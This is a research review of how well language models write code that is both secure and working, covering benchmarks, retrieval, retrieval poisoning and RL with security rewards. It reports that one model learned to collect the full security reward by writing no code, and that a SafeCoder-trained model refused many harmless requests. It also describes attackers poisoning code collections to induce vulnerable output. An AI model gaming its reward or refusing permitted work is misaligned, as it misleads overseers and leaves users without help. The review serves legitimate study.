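Most studies of secure code generation measure security and correctness on different datasets, according to Dai, Xu and Tao (2026). This can hide a trade-off, because an empty function has no vulnerabilities. A model could look secure on one dataset and capable on the other, yet rarely write a program that is both secure and correct.

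*CWEval* (2025) runs two sets of tests on every program. One checks that the program works, and the other gives it an input designed to trigger a particular security flaw. The benchmark has 119 short tasks in five languages and covers 31 types of flaw. The task descriptions don't mention security.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran CWEval on 32 models, with 100 programs per task. Among the newest models at the time, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overall, 94 percent of Gemini's programs worked, so about 66 percent both worked and passed the security test.

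The gap is much larger for agents working in whole repositories. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks. The agent OpenCode, using GPT-5.4, met the functional criteria on 93 percent of tasks but the security criteria on only 28 percent. Missing a few attacks is usually enough to fail a task. Averaged over three agents, GPT-5.4 passed 78 percent of the individual security tests but met the security criteria on 20 percent of tasks. On *RealSec-bench* (2026), which also uses real repositories, every model tested wrote working and secure code on the first attempt in less than 6 percent of cases.

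### Vulnerable code in the search results

The safe and unsafe customer lookups do the same job in nearly the same words, so a retriever will rank them close together and won't systematically favor the safe one. Public collections contain plenty of unsafe code. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 841 pieces of Java code in CodeSearchNet that generate random numbers and found that 684 used a weak, predictable method. This method is dangerous when used to create password-reset links, though it is harmless in uses such as a dice game.

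Models tend to copy such choices. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had to write a C function that displays the contents of a record. The retrieved example used `sprintf`, which writes text into memory without checking that it fits, and GPT-4o used it too. When the prompt also explained the danger, the model switched to `snprintf`, which takes a size limit.

CWEval doesn't involve retrieval, but its results show the same pattern on a larger scale. Some of its Python tasks involve reading YAML files, and the code in the prompt imports an unsafe loader. About 80 percent of the working programs for this type of flaw were vulnerable, mostly because they used that loader. Programs that called the safe loading function instead were all secure. In JavaScript, where the standard loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were vulnerable. Models in the multilingual study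 by Zhu and colleagues likewise followed retrieved solutions whose logic the researchers had reversed.

An attacker can exploit retrieval by adding flawed code to a public collection that the retriever searches, which is known as poisoning. Lin and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a single poisoned example can lead to vulnerabilities in 48 percent of generated programs. Much of that may not be due to the poisoning, since 39 percent of programs in their later experiment were vulnerable even with a clean collection.

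### Adding security knowledge to the prompt

Lin and colleagues' system, CodeGuarder, retrieves security advice along with the usual code examples. They built the advice collection from about 12,000 pairs of functions from real projects, each showing the code before and after a security fix. For each pair, a language model described the code's purpose, the flaw and the fix. The system searches by purpose because a developer's request describes what the program should do, not how it might fail.

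A model first splits each request into smaller steps. A request to find a customer and record the search in a log might become "query the database by email" and "write a log message". The system finds two pieces of advice for each step, keeps the five steps it ranks as riskiest, and adds the advice for those steps to the prompt.

The researchers tested four models on C, C++, Java and Python requests from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of tasks likely to provoke security flaws. The attacker knew what developers would ask for in the targeted poisoning test, but not in the untargeted one. The table shows the average percentage of programs in which an automatic detector found no flaw.

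| Code collection | Ordinary retrieval | With security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8 | 73.1 |
| Poisoned, targeted | 50.6 | 66.5 |
| Poisoned, untargeted | 60.1 | 73.2 |

The advice added 12 to 16 percentage points; the paper's headline improvements of 20 to 32 percent are relative to the starting rates. Models that had the advice and a collection poisoned by a targeted attack wrote secure code more often than models that had a clean collection and no advice, but about a third of their programs were still vulnerable. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, CyberSecEval's detector misses about a fifth of insecure programs, so the true share may be higher.

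The benefit varied widely by type of flaw. For DeepSeek-V3, the advice prevented 89 percent of a broad class of memory errors, 36 percent of SQL injections and only 8 percent of path traversals, in which an attacker uses a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. The way the system ranks steps may partly explain this. It gives a weight of 0.40 to advice about null pointers, a common error in C, but the minimum weight of 0.01 to advice about SQL injection or path traversal. If a request has more than five steps, the system could drop the advice about the database query.

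CodeGuarder's effect on correctness is less clear. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so Lin and colleagues measured how closely the programs resembled reference solutions and found a slight improvement. They also ran HumanEval and MBPP, where pass@1 rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points. But those exercises seldom involve security, so the results don't show whether security advice about database queries makes a model write less correct queries.

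CodeGuarder did less well on CWEval, which tests security and function together. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that a drop in working programs offset much of the security gain. Telling the models to write secure code narrowed the gap on CWEval with little effect on function. But this approach isn't dependable either, because security guidelines in the prompt helped some models on RealSec-bench and made others write less correct code.

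Testing the finished program seems to help. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that retrieves written descriptions of flaws instead of code examples, then tests each program for function and security and repairs it if necessary. For open-weight models, its joint score was 15.5 percent higher than ordinary retrieval's, and function and security both improved.

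### Training with a security reward

Human reviewers are a poor source of security rewards because they often miss vulnerabilities, as the developers in the study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues did. Researchers therefore use automatic rewards from code-analysis tools, models trained to detect flaws, or attacks run against the program, which means the training is not RLHF in the strict sense.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models in two stages. The models first learned from worked examples that cite security rules, such as using the safe YAML loader. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them on several kinds of task, including writing code that an analysis tool found secure and solving ordinary programming problems with code that passed tests.

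At first, the model learned to earn the full security reward by writing no code, because a response without code contains no vulnerabilities. The researchers changed the reward so that only secure code earned a full point, while a refusal earned 0.8. They kept some reward for refusals because the model also had to learn to turn down malicious requests.

The table shows percentages for a model with 14 billion parameters.

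| Benchmark | What counts as success | Before | After rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | Secure | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CyberSecEval | Secure | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CWEval, Python | Working and secure | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Working | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MBPP+ | Working | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Functional scores held roughly steady, but the security gains are much less impressive when the code also has to work. The CWEval scores are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, so the rise from 48 to 52 percent would be a single task, and reinforcement learning contributed nothing to that rise. The CyberSecEval result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers scored it with the same analysis tool that supplied the training reward.

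A high security score can be misleading on its own. In the same comparison, a model trained with SafeCoder, an earlier method, scored 97.9 percent on CodeLMSec, but its joint score on CWEval fell from 48 to 20 percent and its HumanEval+ score fell from 79.9 to 48.8. It also refused many harmless requests.

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) based the reward on a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. They had no tests for their training tasks, so they discouraged broken code by also rewarding programs that stayed close in length and structure to what the original model would have written.

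The joint score rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points across three small models, averaged over two benchmarks. This score gives partial credit to secure programs that only partly work. The "approximately 10%" gain in the paper's abstract is relative. On CWEval alone, the score changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points. All three models improved on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but the two better models wrote slightly less functional code on CWEval, where a drop in function matters more because the tasks involve security.

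Neither experiment was designed to test flaw types that were missing from the training data. PurpCode's training examples covered 90 types, which probably included many of those in the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues concentrated on Python, but they report that a larger version of their model also wrote more secure code in C, C++, Java, PHP and Rust. This transfer between languages is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model trained to avoid SQL injection would also avoid path traversal.

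### When the security signal is wrong

A model can raise its security reward without becoming more secure if the reward is unreliable. Le and colleagues measured this problem with GPT-5.4-mini, using feedback to repair programs rather than to train the model. The model revised its CWEval programs over five rounds, guided by one of four kinds of feedback. For each kind, the table shows the improvement according to that feedback and the change in the joint score on CWEval's hidden tests, both in percentage points.

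| Source of feedback | Reported improvement | Change in joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run on the program, with the results checked separately | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| Code-analysis tool | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by a language model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The first row is Le and colleagues' own system, FALCON. One model writes scripts that attack the program, and the system records what happens when they run. Fixed rules then look for signs of a successful attack, and a language model judges only the unclear cases. These records are easier to judge than source code, which requires predicting what the program might do. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 judged the records correctly 88 percent of the time and source code 61 percent of the time.

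The researchers also used FALCON as a reward in reinforcement learning with two small Qwen models. Every version of the training raised the reward it trained on, but the joint scores on hidden tests varied. FALCON did better than an analysis tool or a learned reward, and combining it with one of them did better still, which suggests that different checks catch different mistakes.

The benefit was much smaller in whole repositories. When agents used FALCON's feedback on SusVibes, the share of tasks that met the security criteria rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, it went from 20 to 25 percent.

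### Does training for correctness improve security by itself?

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Wu, Du and colleagues retrained one of their models without the security reward, keeping only the rewards meant to preserve function and format. They report that its functional score was 2.4 points higher than the untrained model's, but its security score was only 0.5 points higher. The training didn't run functional tests, so this is only indirect evidence about test-based reinforcement learning. A better experiment would train a model on test results alone and run CWEval before and after.

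Comparisons of successive models cover much more training but can't isolate its effects. *Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval, with ten attempts per task. Most versions solved about 90 percent or more of the tasks when security didn't count. Requiring the code to be secure as well lowered the newest version's score by 10 points for GPT, 18 for Claude and 25 for Llama.

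The title of that study understates the improvement in GPT and Claude. The gain of about 5 points that the researchers call marginal covers only the first step, such as from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, the gap narrowed by an estimated 22 points. Llama's gap didn't shrink significantly, but this isn't a general weakness of open models, since Santos de Moura and colleagues found a significant narrowing in all five open-weight families they tested, although for some it depended on the number of attempts.

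They also found that the joint score rose in every family. Between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69 to 94 percent, and the share that were both working and secure rose from about 38 to 66 percent. If working programs had been no more likely to be secure than before, the second share would have reached only about 52 percent. So roughly half of its increase came from more programs working, and the other half from working programs being secure more often.

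The second half may not result from training for correctness. The newer Gemini model reasons before it answers, and Google may also have trained it specifically on security. Its training data may also have included some of the tasks, since CWEval is older than most of the models tested.

Some flaws have hardly improved. Almost every model still generates code that writes user input straight into log files, which lets an attacker add false entries by including a line break. The fix is a single step, but an ordinary functional test wouldn't check for it.

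Other flaws have become more common as models write more sophisticated code. In one CWEval task, a program has to search a text for the user's input. Older models wrote a plain text search, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the input as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. This makes the search more flexible, but it also lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes so long to match that the program stops responding.
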